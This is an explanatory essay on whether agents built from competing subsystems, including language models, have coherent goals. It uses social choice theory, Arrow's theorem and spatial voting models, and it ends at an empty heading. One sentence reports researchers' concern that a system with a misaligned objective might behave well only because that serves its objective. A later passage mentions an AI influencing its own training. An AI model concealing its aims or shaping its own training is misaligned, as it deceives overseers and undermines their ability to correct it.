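# Whether agents built from competing internal subsystems can have stable, coherent goals

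## What would it mean for an agent made of parts to have a goal?

Economists and computer scientists use the word "agent" for anything whose behaviour can be understood as choosing among options, such as a person, a rat in a maze, a company or a chess program. In the simplest theory, an agent has one goal, and everything it does is an attempt to reach it. Many agents don't fit this theory well. A person working late may want to finish a chapter and also want to go to bed. A language model, a neural network that learns to continue text, has learned from the writing of millions of authors who disagreed with one another. Engineers now also build systems from several language models, some of which produce work while others check it.

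Groups of people have a similar difficulty, and the mathematics of it is well developed. Social choice theory studies procedures that turn the votes or preferences of many individuals into one decision. One of its founding puzzles comes from the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that a majority's preferences can be inconsistent even when each voter's preferences are consistent. If a mind or a machine has parts with different preferences, the same puzzle may arise inside it. Finding out requires a definition of "goal" that does not assume the agent has only one.

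### Reading a goal off choices

The usual starting point is preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a comparison that belongs to someone. For example, Ana prefers tea to coffee, whatever the merits of tea. A preference relation is the set of all such comparisons over a fixed list of options. A ≽ B means "A is at least as good as B". If A ≽ B holds but B ≽ A does not, the agent strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B. If both hold, the agent is indifferent between them.

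Theorists usually require the preference relation ≽ to be complete and transitive. It is complete if, for any two options, at least one of A ≽ B and B ≽ A holds. It is transitive if A ≽ C whenever A ≽ B and B ≽ C. If both conditions hold and the list of options is finite, one can rank the options, with ties where needed, and give each a number u so that u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≽ B. This assignment of numbers is a utility function. At this stage the numbers represent only the order of the options, so 3, 2, 1 and 900, 2, 1 describe the same preferences. No utility function exists if the preferences form a cycle, with the agent strictly preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, because u(A) would have to be larger than itself.

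Nobody can observe ≽ directly. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference through choice. Most economists never followed him in dropping the mental side altogether, but his method survived as revealed preference. If the agent takes A from a menu that also contains B, the observer records A ≽ B, and after enough menus checks whether the records fit one ranking. The preference an observer would infer this way is the agent's revealed goal. The inference is only as good as the description of the menu. The Stanford entry gives the example of a guest who stays for tea when the alternative is going home, but goes home when the host offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The guest seems to have reversed a preference between tea and home only if the description of the menu leaves out how the second offer changed what staying for tea would mean.

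Real choosers are also sometimes inconsistent, so a test for goals needs to allow some inconsistency. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five language models which of two moral violations was worse, and collected 60 sets of such comparisons. In 36 sets, the more likely answers fit a single ranking. Only 8 sets passed when the test required odds of at least nine to one on every pair. Showing the same pairs in reverse order changed the result in 26 of 30 cases. When the researchers averaged each model's answers over all its sets, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, but it matched none of the individual sets. An observer can therefore find a revealed goal that was created by the averaging. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) sensibly concludes that a model's architecture does not guarantee consistency,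 so researchers have to test for it before they can speak of the model's preferences.

An agent may rank outcomes consistently without that ranking having much effect on its other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, let seven language models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as lives saved in one country or another, and fitted a ranking to each model's choices. The rankings predicted choices held back from the fitting with 94.4% accuracy on average. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and other texts for a mock competition whose sponsor would fund either a high-ranked or a low-ranked outcome if the text won. Blind judges preferred the text written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the models were simply urged to try hard, their texts won 76.8% of comparisons. So a goal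 inferred from one kind of choice applies to that kind of choice, and it takes further evidence to show that it guides other behaviour. Safety researchers also worry about the opposite gap, in which a system with a misaligned objective behaves well because good behaviour serves that objective (*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, 2026).

Whether machines have preferences is disputed. Mentalists hold that preferences are states of mind, so a machine can at most behave as if it had them. Functionalists count a preference as real if the best explanation of the behaviour requires it. The functionalist standard is more convenient for parts of agents, because we can ask whether a circuit in a network or an appetite in a person works like a chooser without first settling whether it has a mind.

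### Parts and the rules that join them

A subagent is a part of an agent that we can usefully describe as having its own preferences. A composite agent is one whose choices result from the interaction of its subagents.

An agent made of parts needs an aggregation rule to turn many preferences into one choice. For a choice between two options, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* writes this rule as a function of individual votes, each +1 for the first option or −1 for the second. Majority rule adds up the votes and takes the sign of the total. Weighted majority rule multiplies each vote by a weight before adding. Dictatorship copies the vote of one fixed individual. The function specifies only which inputs lead to which output, so very different mechanisms can compute the same one. Majority rule could therefore correctly describe a brain even if nothing in it counts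 votes.

Internal structure is the broader concept, covering all the rules that determine which parts decide what, in what order, and which can block a change. Two agents with identical subagents can behave quite differently if, in only one of them, a single part can veto any change to the status quo, the option that stands if no change is approved.

*Why Subagents?*, a 2019 essay by John Wentworth, describes a person choosing pizza as a composite agent with two subagents. One cares only about getting pepperoni, and the other only about getting mushrooms. The aggregation rule is unanimous consent, and the internal structure makes the pizza already on the table the status quo.

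*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) models a single network as a combination of subagents. Each subagent is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as the next word, and the more probability it gives an outcome, the more it favours that outcome. The paper combines subagents by logarithmic pooling, which raises each distribution to the power of a fixed weight, multiplies the results together and rescales them so that the probabilities sum to one. Taking a weighted average instead would be equivalent to picking one subagent at random and using its distribution. The internal structure consists of the weights and the fact that every subagent affects every word. The subagents are a way to write the network's output as a combination of simpler ones, and the mathematics alone does not show that a trained network contains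 them.

Zhou and Ackerman use a panel of three language models as judges. Each model reads two texts and picks the better one or declares a tie, and the majority decides. The panel's structure also includes some less obvious rules. The judges see each pair in both orders, none of them is told which prize was attached to which text, and the experimenters leave tied panels out of the count. Changing any of these rules might lead the panel to favour different writing, even with the same three models.

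### Three consistent parts, one circle

The smallest case in which combining subagents' preferences goes wrong has three subagents and three options. Suppose a person has a free afternoon and could rest, work or play football. Fatigue ranks rest first, then work, then football. Ambition ranks work first, then football because it keeps the person fit, then rest. Boredom ranks football first, then rest, then work.

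| Subagent | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | rest | work | play |
| Ambition | work | play | rest |
| Boredom | play | rest | work |

Each row is complete and transitive and has a utility function. Suppose the person chooses between two options at a time by majority. Fatigue and boredom rank rest above work, fatigue and ambition rank work above play, and ambition and boredom rank play above rest, so the person's choices form a cycle.

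This is Condorcet's paradox, with the parts of one person as the voters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* points out that the majority has no best option even though every voter has one. An outsider who took the person for a single-minded agent would conclude that something inside was muddled, but each part's ranking is consistent. The cycle depends on both the mix of rankings and the rule for combining them. If boredom came to rank work above rest, with play still on top, work would beat both rivals and the cycle would vanish. It would also vanish if ambition decided alone. Other rules have their own problems, since Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule can meet a short list of reasonable-looking conditions for every mix of rankings.

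Circles of this kind occur in practice. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, gave language models dilemmas in which a runaway car must hit one of two people. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. The researchers suggest that such a model may contain several consistent rankings and that its answers mix them, much as an assembly's votes mix the rankings of its members.

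A circle of preferences does not prove that there are consistent parts behind it, though. The Stanford entry on preferences describes a woman choosing between boxes that each hold a red, a green and a blue Christmas ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue, and she finds every other pair of balls equally attractive. Her choices form a circle, as in the free afternoon example. But her preferences among the red balls alone already violate transitivity, because she prefers ball 1 to ball 2 yet finds ball 3 as attractive as either. The inconsistency is within the parts as well as between them, and nobody could tell this from her choices among whole boxes.

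### Coherent, stable, predictable, exploitable

An agent's goal can be called steady in several senses. The agent's choices are coherent if they contain no cycles and fit a single ranking of the options. Its goal is stable if it would make the same choice from the same options next month as today. The agent is predictable if an observer can forecast its choices, and unexploitable if no outsider can profit at its expense. Writers on rational agents often discuss these properties together, but an agent can easily have some without the others.

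The person with the free afternoon is incoherent but, if the three rankings never change, stable. An observer who has seen the three pairwise choices can predict every later one. This predictability makes the circle dangerous, because an outsider who knows the pattern can charge the person a small fee for each step around it (a money pump).

If a lottery replaces the majority vote among the same three subagents, each decision goes to one of them at random and follows that subagent's consistent ranking. Over many afternoons, the agent still chooses rest over work, work over play, and play over rest, each two times in three, so its overall record is circular. These odds are stable, but even the best possible forecast of a single choice is wrong a third of the time. An observer who knows about the lottery can at least get the odds right, which is impossible for anyone who assumes a single ranking.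 Chawla and colleagues found the same advantage in real data across seven language models and four tasks, where a mixture of rankings often predicted unseen comparisons better than a single ranking did.

Wasson and colleagues' results fit poorly with this finding. Only 13 of their 60 sets of moral choices were compatible with any mixture of consistent rankings. Both findings can be true, because a mixture may forecast choices better than a single ranking without describing them exactly. Better forecasts are therefore weak evidence that the rankings in the mixture really exist.

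An agent can also be coherent at every moment but unstable over the day. Before lunch, a hungry person ranks a sandwich above every other option; an hour later, they rank it last. Because this change is predictable, a vendor could profit by selling them the sandwich at noon, buying back the uneaten half cheaply at one, and selling it to them again the next day. The person's choices over the whole day contradict each other, so anyone who claims that an agent is coherent has to specify the period they mean. In agents built on language models, the loss of stability is called goal drift, as in the title of *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026).

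If one fixed part, such as boredom, makes every decision, the person's choices are coherent, stable and predictable, and no money pump will work. Outsiders can still steer the person by changing the options. An employer who wants the work done can cancel the football and lock the room with the sofa, so that boredom has only the desk to pick. A seller who knows the most boredom would pay for an afternoon's football can charge exactly that, so here predictability helps the outsider. Fatigue and ambition get what they want only when boredom's choice happens to suit them, so coherent choices don't show that the agent's parts are doing well.

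An agent at the other extreme refuses every change. It is as stable as an agent can be, and hard to exploit because it never trades, but it keeps a plain cheese pizza even when both of its subagents would like toppings. Wentworth's diner does better by accepting any change that neither subagent objects to, so it moves from plain cheese to pepperoni and mushroom together. Between pepperoni alone and mushroom alone, it keeps whichever it already has. Such a diner has incomplete preferences, which differ from indifference because an indifferent diner would swap freely.

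If fatigue, ambition and boredom are subject to the same unanimity rule, every proposed change is blocked by at least one of them. A person therefore spends the afternoon wherever they started it, whether on the sofa or at the desk. An observer would infer that the person on the sofa prefers rest to work and that the person at the desk prefers work to rest, even though the two would be identical inside.

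## Is a mind like a committee?

The person with the free afternoon behaved like a committee of three. People have long compared minds to groups. Plato's *Republic* explains justice in the soul through justice in the state. In 1954 Kenneth May used such a comparison to explain an experimental finding that people who choose between options two at a time often produce cycles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he proposed that a person prefers whichever option is better by more criteria. The criteria then act as voters, and Condorcet's paradox follows.

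Arrow and his successors wrote their theorems about citizens, who have interests of their own. Arrow thought nobody could measure one citizen's desires against another's. But an appetite may have no interests apart from the person's, and a brain might well be able to weigh hunger against thirst. So applying the theorems within a single agent needs a separate justification.

### Two souls and a game between them

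Goethe's Faust complains that "two souls, alas, do dwell within this breast." *Goethe's Faust, Arrow's Possibility Theorem and the Individual Decision-Taker* (Steedman and Krause, 1986) applies Arrow's theorem to one person instead of a society. The theorem casts doubt on whether a person who judges options along several dimensions with no common measure has one overall ranking. In *Faustian Agents*, Vienneau (2010) notes that such a person can still have a best choice, or several tied ones, from each set of options. Krause later called an agent's method of choosing among its rankings its "character". This method is an aggregation rule, so two people with identical desires could have different characters.

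Kavka (1991), in *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?*, treats a person's choice as the outcome of a game between subagents that each pursue one value. What the person does therefore depends on the rules of the game as well as on how the subagents rank the options. This account challenges the common assumption among economists and philosophers that an individual's choices accurately reflect underlying values and that only collective choice is problematic.

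One of Kavka's examples is an internal prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly but both end up worse off than if neither had. Suppose ambition controls whether a person stops work at six or at midnight, and fatigue controls whether the person gets up at seven or at ten. Ambition prefers midnight whatever fatigue does, and fatigue prefers ten whatever ambition does, so the person works until midnight and sleeps until ten. Yet ambition would get more done, and fatigue would get better rest, if the person stopped at six and got up at seven.

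Musialik and Musialik (2019), in *Multiple Utility Concepts*, see a further advantage in Kavka's approach. Most theories that give a person several values eventually bring back a single one, either by weighting the values or by adding a higher-level preference that ranks them. Modelling the subagents as players in a game avoids both, because each subagent only has to compare outcomes by its own standards. The weakness is that a theorist can invent a table of payoffs to fit almost any behaviour, so Musialik and Musialik would prefer to derive the payoffs from what each subagent wants. They suggest starting from the fact that all the subagents have to live with the same combined result. For example, when the ambitious subagent keeps the person up late, the one that wants rest has to live with that too.

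### Arrow's theorem

Arrow's theorem is more general than any one game or voting method. It concerns a finite number of individuals who each rank a fixed set of options. Each ranking is complete and transitive, and may include ties. A profile is a list with one ranking for each individual, and an aggregation rule turns each profile into a single relation ≽ over the options. Arrow asked whether a rule could meet five conditions, given here in the standard modern form.

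| Condition | Exact requirement | Read for subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule has an output for every possible profile | The agent can handle any mix of rankings in its parts |
| Social ordering | The output ≽ is always complete and transitive | The agent always has one ranking of the options |
| Weak Pareto | If every individual strictly prefers x to y, then x ≻ y | If every part prefers rest to work, so does the agent |
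| Non-dictatorship | There is no individual whose strict preference for any x over any y guarantees x ≻ y in every profile | No part gets its way on every pair, whatever the other parts want |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | If each individual ranks x against y the same way in two profiles, the outputs also rank x against y the same way | The choice between rest and work depends only on how the parts compare rest and work |

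The theorem is that with more than two options, no rule meets all five.

The core of one proof reuses the free-afternoon example. Call a group of subagents decisive if, for any pair of options x and y, x ≻ y whenever all its members prefer x to y. By weak Pareto, the group of all subagents is decisive. Split any decisive group with at least two members into two smaller groups, G and H. Let G rank x, y, z in that order, let H rank z, x, y, and let everyone else rank y, z, x. G and H both prefer x to y, so x ≻ y. Because the output is complete and transitive, either x ≻ z or z ≻ y. But only G prefers x to z, and only H prefers z to y, so one of these smaller groups has prevailed against everyone else. By independence, it will prevail on that pair however anyone ranks the third option. A further step, using weak Pareto, extends this to every pair, so the smaller group is also decisive. Repeating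 the argument shrinks the group until one subagent is left, and that subagent is a dictator.

### Does one mind have to meet the conditions?

Arrow defended unrestricted domain by pointing out that people may have to choose a rule before they know what anyone will want. An engineer who fixes a system's design before training it is in much the same position, though a person with settled values may not be. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued in 1985 that the condition makes no sense when the "voters" are moral values, because a value can rank two given acts in only one way. If honesty ranks telling a friend the truth above lying to her, it cannot reverse that ranking tomorrow. *Plural identities and preference formation* (Binder, 2014) describes Hurley's objection as one about supervenience, the principle that two things cannot differ in value unless they also differ in some other respect.

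Hurley's objection has less force against appetites. Rest comes first in fatigue's ranking after a bad night and last after a long sleep. We could count rest when tired and rest when fresh as different options, much as a fuller description of the menu accounts for the guest who turned down tea. We could then no longer ask what the person would choose from the same options in another mood, which is the question of stability. Binder also points out that a theory of how people combine their values has to work for people with different values, even if each person's values are fixed.

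Even where Hurley is right, her argument blocks the theorem but does not prevent cycles. *Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem* (Gaertner, 2018) describes a choice among four designs of increasing power, a, b, c and d, by three criteria. Weight ranks them a, b, c, d. Power-to-weight ratio ranks them c, b, d, a, and cost ranks them d, a, b, c. These rankings are fixed, yet on a majority of criteria a beats b, b beats d, and d beats a. There are also impossibility theorems for a single fixed profile. They replace independence with a neutrality condition, which requires the same treatment for any two pairs of options with the same pattern of support. A mind has little reason to be neutral, since thirst can reasonably count for more in a choice of drinks than in a choice of careers.

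The case for social ordering is stronger for a mind than for a society. The economist James Buchanan objected that Arrow was demanding from groups a kind of rationality that belongs only to individuals, but that objection does not apply when the whole is an individual. Arrow later defended the condition on the ground that an agent with a ranking reaches the same choice however it breaks up the menu, and this defence applies to a mind too. The person with the free afternoon lacks this consistency, ending up with football if they compare rest with work first and then the winner with football, but with rest if they start with work and football. The condition can be weakened so that the agent's strict preferences must be transitive but its indifference need not be. Allan Gibbard showed that the additional rules this allows give power to an oligarchy, a group that decides whenever it is unanimous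 and in which each member can block a strict preference against its own.

An agent can violate weak Pareto even though this means acting against the preferences of all its parts, as happens in Kavka's prisoner's dilemma. A real mind meets the condition only if its parts interact in the right way, and nothing guarantees that they do.

Non-dictatorship is the condition a mind can most easily give up. It protects citizens from domination, but a desire for football has no obvious right to a share of power, so a person who always follows their conscience may be doing nothing wrong. Gaertner finds opposite views of the condition in two fields that seem not to know each other's work. In the philosophy of science, Marcel Weber argued in 2011 that fruitfulness should override every other virtue of a theory. In engineering design, Michael Scott and Erik Antonsson argued in 1999 that it is not rational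 to let one criterion decide everything. Arrow required only that no individual always prevail, not that all have equal weight, so his condition is compatible with some critics' correct point that criteria, unlike voters, rarely deserve equal weight.

Arrow's definition of a dictator can also mislead anyone looking for the part of a mind that is in charge. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a committee of three votes by majority, and one member, Zelig, always adopts the preferences of whoever sits nearest. Zelig is therefore always on the winning side and counts as a dictator, although he only follows. This is possible only because the domain is restricted to cases where Zelig agrees with at least one colleague. A part of a mind that only rationalised whatever the stronger impulses wanted would also seem to be in charge. To tell whether a part rules or follows, one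 has to change its preferences while holding the other parts' preferences fixed, and see whether the choice changes.

Giving up independence lets the agent use more information about its subagents' preferences. Under the Borda count, each subagent ranks four options, which get four, three, two and one points in order. Suppose one subagent ranks the options A, B, C, D and two others rank them B, A, C, D. B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the first subagent then moves B to the bottom of its list, A wins by 10 to 9, although every subagent still ranks A and B in the same order as before. In a parliament, this gives members a reason to misreport their rankings, and Borda is said to have answered that he had designed the method for honest people. Subagents too simple to foresee the result of a vote cannot manipulate it this way, so the method may be safer inside a mind than in a parliament. The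 agent is still less stable, because its choice between A and B can flip when its subagents change only how they rank C or D.

### What a mind can do that a society cannot

Arrow allowed his rules to use only rankings because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility, a magnitude in that person's mind, to another's. His argument is much weaker inside one agent, where the magnitudes are in the same mind. But measuring how strongly each part wants something is not enough, because Amartya Sen showed that the impossibility remains unless the strengths can also be compared between individuals.

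The comparison can be quite rough. Suppose fatigue grades rest as excellent, work as poor and football as terrible. Ambition grades work as excellent, football as fair and rest as poor. Boredom grades football as excellent, rest as good and work as poor. These grades give the same rankings that produced the cycle. If the person goes by each option's middle grade, rest gets good, football fair and work poor, and the cycle is gone. With an odd number of parts, this method satisfies all of Arrow's conditions once they are reworded for grades. It depends on the parts using the grades in the same way. If fatigue's "excellent" might mean no more than ambition's "fair", the grades carry no more information than the rankings, and a close relative of Arrow's theorem applies.

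Whether minds have such a common scale is an empirical question, and they may have one for some purposes but not others. Gaertner discusses Samir Okasha's example of a scientist who ranks theories by how probable they were before the evidence and by how probable they make the evidence. Both are probabilities, so the scientist can multiply them to get one ranking. Jacob Stegenga objects that most virtues of a theory, such as simplicity and scope, have no comparable numbers. Similarly, hunger and thirst might share a scale with each other but not with loyalty.

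A mind can also change the subagents that vote in it. People suppress some desires and cultivate others, and engineers can retrain a network. A democracy has no acceptable way to do the same to its voters. Changing a subagent may remove a cycle, as it did when boredom came to rank work above rest. But something has to decide which subagent to change, and if the same three subagents decide by majority vote, their votes may form a cycle over that choice too.

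Overruling the parts raises a similar difficulty. Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin described a person as a series of short-sighted selves, one for each period, under a planner who cares about all the periods. Amitai Etzioni objected that this restores a single utility function at a higher level, and Musialik and Musialik endorse his criticism. It is a good objection to a theory of plural values. But a planner that reliably overruled the short-sighted selves would help keep the agent's goals stable, so the question for stability is how reliably it does so.

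### Choosing with the conflict unresolved

Everything so far assumes that an agent ought to settle its conflicts before it acts. Levi (1982), in *Conflict and Social Agency*, denied this for both persons and groups. He counted any system, whether a human being, a government or an automaton, as an agent if we can ascribe choices, beliefs and values to it and can sensibly criticise it by the norms of rational choice. The underlying mechanism is irrelevant. A firm's decision may consist entirely of its employees' decisions, just as a person's may consist entirely of events in neurons.

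Levi's main example comes from the economist Maurice Allais. An urn holds 1 red, 89 white and 10 blue balls. In the first situation, a person chooses between $1 million for certain and a gamble that pays nothing on red, $1 million on white and $5 million on blue. In the second, the person chooses between a gamble that pays $1 million on red or blue and one that pays $5 million on blue alone. Allais found that prudent people mostly take the certain million in the first situation and the chance of $5 million in the second. No one who maximises expected utility can strictly prefer this pair of choices, because in each situation the safer option is better exactly when the step from nothing to $1 million is worth more than ten times the step from $1 million to $5 million.

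Levi suggested that the person may not have decided whether that ratio is above or below ten. One could picture a cautious subagent that puts it above ten and a bold one that puts it below. Expected utility then can't settle the choice, so the person compares the worst outcomes instead. That favours the certain million in the first situation. In the second, the worst outcome of both options is nothing, so the person compares the next worst and takes the chance of five million. In neither situation does the person prefer the chosen option all things considered. If Levi is right, an observer who infers a goal from such choices will find a contradiction, when the person has only left the ratio undecided.

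Levi read Arrow's theorem the same way. Non-dictatorship stops a society from adopting one citizen's ranking, and the ban on comparing strengths of preference, together with the remaining conditions, stops it from adopting any other. Arrow still required the society to settle on a ranking, a requirement Levi would drop. He admitted that this does not fully dispose of the theorem, because a mind that can never resolve any of its conflicts is much worse off than one that may sometimes act without resolving them. He was therefore also willing to allow some comparisons of strength, and in some cases even a dictator.

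Levi's agent leaves some pairs of options unranked. Binder asked what happens when the parts do too, as when someone, as a parent, refuses to rank a child against a sum of money. Binder's first theorem assumes that there are at least two parts and three options, and that the agent's preference must be transitive whatever the parts prefer. It also assumes that for each pair of options, some part can decide the agent's preference if the others have none, and that extra support for an option never reverses a preference for it. It follows that one part dictates the agent's preferences, and that the agent has no preference wherever that part has none.

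Spreading power more widely makes things worse, because the agent's preferences can then form a cycle. If every part can settle any pair of options that no other part ranks, two parts and four options are enough. Suppose a diner's palate compares only dishes of the same kind, and prefers tomato soup to leek soup and leek pie to tomato pie. The diner's digestion compares only dishes made with the same vegetable, and prefers leek soup to leek pie and tomato pie to tomato soup. The two parts never compare the same pair, so they never disagree and each settles the pairs it ranks. As a result, the diner prefers tomato soup to leek soup, leek soup to leek pie, leek pie to tomato pie, and tomato pie to tomato soup.

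Binder's solution is to restrict how the parts' rankings fit together. If one part ranks x above y, and the same or another part ranks y above z, then some part must rank x above z. The agent can then prefer x to y whenever at least one part does and none prefers the reverse, and its preferences will be transitive without a dictator. The diner's two parts fail this requirement because neither compares tomato soup with leek pie. Missing comparisons can therefore cause as much trouble as conflicting rankings, and making each part consistent on its own does not solve the problem.

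### Are the parts agents at all?

Some AI safety researchers want a much richer theory of parts and wholes than voting provides. In *Hierarchical Agency*, an essay written as a conversation with the language model Claude, Jan Kulveit (2024) starts by observing that agents often consist of other agents, as states and corporations do. Kulveit judges both the parts and the whole by the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, under which a thing counts as an agent if ascribing beliefs and goals to it helps predict what it does. An ant colony would probably pass this test, and a crowd in a shopping mall would not.

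Kulveit compares the current understanding of the subject to that of conflict before game theory, when generals and gamblers each knew part of it but nobody had described it mathematically. Kulveit wants a theory that describes the parts and the whole with the same kind of mathematical object. A formalism in which agents vote and the result is a "contract" doesn't meet this requirement. The theory would also cover conflicts between levels, such as a whole that gains agency at the expense of its parts. One application is an AI system in which some parts track helpfulness and others harmlessness, and which may influence its own further training. Kulveit also wants to be able to express the difference between a mind that suppresses its parts and one that treats them kindly.

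Arrow's framework describes a group and its members in partly the same terms. Its inputs are the members' rankings, and its output, if the social ordering condition holds, is also a ranking. Arrow's theorem shows how hard it is to get even this much similarity between the two levels. The framework doesn't represent beliefs, or goals that one level has about the other.

A reader's review of the essay offers a small model of when parts together form an agent. A decision counts as intended if some combination of beliefs and utilities would make it the single best choice. Two players each choose heads, tails or the toss of a fair coin. If both toss, each can be understood as trying to match or mismatch the other, so each player's decision can count as intended. The pair's decision can't, because tossing both coins yields the average of four results, which is never better than the best of the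 four. If both players pick a fixed side, the pair does have a collective intention. In this model, good evidence that the parts are agents is not evidence that the whole is one.

Critics of the approach doubt that the parts are agents. They say that computer scientists like the idea more than neuroscientists do, and that a mind's components have different abilities and tendencies but nothing like goals. In their view, a memory system or a visual area performs a function, and describing it as a negotiator doesn't help predict what it will do.

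This may well be right about many components, but voting theory requires less than the critics assume. A part must rank the options consistently, and changing its ranking must sometimes change the choice. It doesn't need a plan, a point of view, or awareness. The weight criterion in Gaertner's example has a consistent ranking but no foresight. In *Arrow's Theorem and Democratic Political Practice*, Pyne observes that Arrow's assumptions leave open how a ranking is embodied, and borrows the example of shoppers whose intentions are on a list in their pocket and not in their heads.

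Other results assume more about the parts. Strategic voting requires parts that can anticipate one another, and Kavka's games require parts that control separate actions. The critics' objection is stronger against these results, and it is also a reason not to apply the voting results too readily. Since a theorist can often invent rankings that reproduce a set of choices after the fact, the ranking ascribed to a part has to hold up on new menus and when someone alters the part directly. Arrow's theorem does not apply to a part whose apparent ranking changes with every menu, because such a part does not qualify as a voter.

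## When does majority rule among the parts go in circles?

In the free-afternoon example, majority voting among fatigue, ambition and boredom went in a circle because of the way their three rankings differed. One example can't show whether such cycles are unusual or normal. Political scientists answered that question for voters by treating options as points in a space, where options can be close together or far apart, with compromises in between.

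Suppose the same three subagents are planning the person's week. Each option is a pair of numbers giving the change from the usual hours of work, then the change from the usual hours of football. Each subagent has an ideal point, the option it likes best. Fatigue wants no change, so its ideal point is A = (0, 0). Ambition wants four more hours of work, B = (4, 0), and boredom wants three more hours of football, C = (0, 3). Of any two options, each subagent prefers the one with the shorter straight-line distance to its ideal point. Every subagent therefore has a complete and transitive ranking of all possible weeks, so any cycle must come from the voting.

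### One line, one winner

Suppose first that the person has exactly four extra hours to divide between work and football. The options then lie along a line from all football to all work, and the hours of work are enough to identify each one. Boredom's favourite on this line has half an hour of work, fatigue's has two hours and ambition's has four. (Fatigue would rather have no extra hours at all, but the even split is the closest it can get.)

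The even split wins every vote. Boredom and fatigue both reject any plan with more work, and ambition and fatigue both reject any plan with less. This is a case of the median voter theorem, which the economist Duncan Black published in 1948. The theorem requires single-peaked preferences, which means that each voter likes options less the further they lie from the voter's favourite in either direction. It doesn't require distances. If an odd number of voters all have such preferences along the same line, the median voter's favourite beats every other option. Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, also proves that the majority's preferences are then transitive, so there are no cycles anywhere on the line.

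When preferences depend on distance, the majority agrees with the median voter about every pair of options. Someone watching this person divide the four hours would infer a single goal, the even split, and could explain every choice without knowing that ambition and boredom existed. If ambition came to want three hours of work instead of four, no choice would change. The agent is coherent, and its revealed goal is stable as long as the same subagent remains the median voter.

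The three subagents' preferences for the free afternoon aren't single-peaked along any line. If they were, no subagent would rank the middle option last, but rest, work and play each came last for one of them. Majority rule can still avoid cycles when only some voters' preferences are single-peaked along the same line. *Partial Single-Peakedness* describes Richard Niemi's 1969 simulations of votes on three options, in which the majority's ranking was more likely to be transitive when more voters had single-peaked preferences. The likelihood also rose with the size of the group.

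### Why a second dimension breaks the result

*Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) points out that Black's result does not extend to options that differ in more than one dimension. It fails in the example because which subagent is in the middle depends on the direction in which the options vary. When work and football compete for four hours, fatigue is in the middle. If each extra hour of work brings an hour of football, fatigue prefers none of either, boredom prefers an hour and a half of each, and ambition prefers two hours of each, so boredom decides. If each extra hour of work brings two hours of football, ambition decides.

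An option can beat all others in the plane only if it wins on every line through it. In 1967 Charles Plott showed that this rarely happens. If an odd number of voters have different ideal points and each prefers options closer to their own, one ideal point must lie exactly at the winning option. The others must form pairs on opposite sides of that option, each pair on a straight line through it, so that every voter's pull in one direction is balanced by another's in the opposite direction.

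Three subagents meet this condition only if their ideal points lie on one line, which A, B and C do not. Suppose two more subagents joined, with ideal points at (2, 1.5) and (4, 3). The plan (2, 1.5) would then beat every other, because it lies midway between B and C and also midway between A and (4, 3). But if the last subagent wanted six minutes less football, at (4, 2.9), the symmetry would be gone and some other plan would beat (2, 1.5). A continuous spread of voters needs balance too. McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar (1980), in *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions*, found that for a plan to be unbeaten, as many voters must want to move from it into any cone of directions as into the opposite cone.

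### Losing to a mirror image

Median lines help explain why an option without this symmetry always loses to some other option. A median line has no more than half of the ideal points on either side of it. All three sides of the triangle ABC are median lines. The line through A and B, for example, has C on one side and no ideal point on the other.

*Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) gives the argument. Take any option x that is not on some median line, and let x′ be its mirror image across that line. A subagent whose ideal point lies on the line is equally far from x and x′, so it is indifferent between them. Take an option y just short of x′ on the straight path from x. The points equally far from x and y form a line parallel to the median line, slightly closer to x than the median line is. Every ideal point on the median line or beyond it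 is therefore closer to y than to x. With an odd number of subagents, those ideal points are a majority by the definition of a median line, so y beats x.

The person in the example starts with the plan (1, 1), an extra hour each of work and football. Its mirror image across the line AB is (1, −1). A proposal just short of that, (1, −0.9), is slightly better for both fatigue and ambition, so it wins. The remaining three proposals are made the same way, using BC, then AC, then AB again as the mirror. The table gives each option's distance from the three ideal points.

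| Option | From A (fatigue) | From B (ambition) | From C (boredom) | Who prefers it to the option above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.414 | 3.162 | 2.236 | |
| (1, −0.9) | 1.345 | 3.132 | 4.026 | fatigue and ambition |
| (3.96, 3.05) | 4.998 | 3.050 | 3.960 | ambition and boredom |
| (−3.9, 3.05) | 4.951 | 8.468 | 3.900 | fatigue and boredom |
| (−3.9, −3.0) | 4.920 | 8.450 | 7.156 | fatigue and ambition |

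After four votes, the person works almost four hours less than usual and plays three hours less football. Fatigue and boredom are each more than three times as far from their ideal points as at the start, and ambition is more than two and a half times as far. All three would vote to go back to (1, 1), which would complete a cycle of five options.

No subagent made a mistake. In each vote, the two subagents in the majority gained less than a tenth of a unit, while the third lost between 1.8 and 5.4 units. A majority vote counts only who gains and who loses, not by how much. If each subagent ignored improvements smaller than a tenth of a unit, all four proposals would fail. In *Stability induced by no quibbling*, Feld and Grofman study how much stability voters create by ignoring small differences.

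### Cycles through everything

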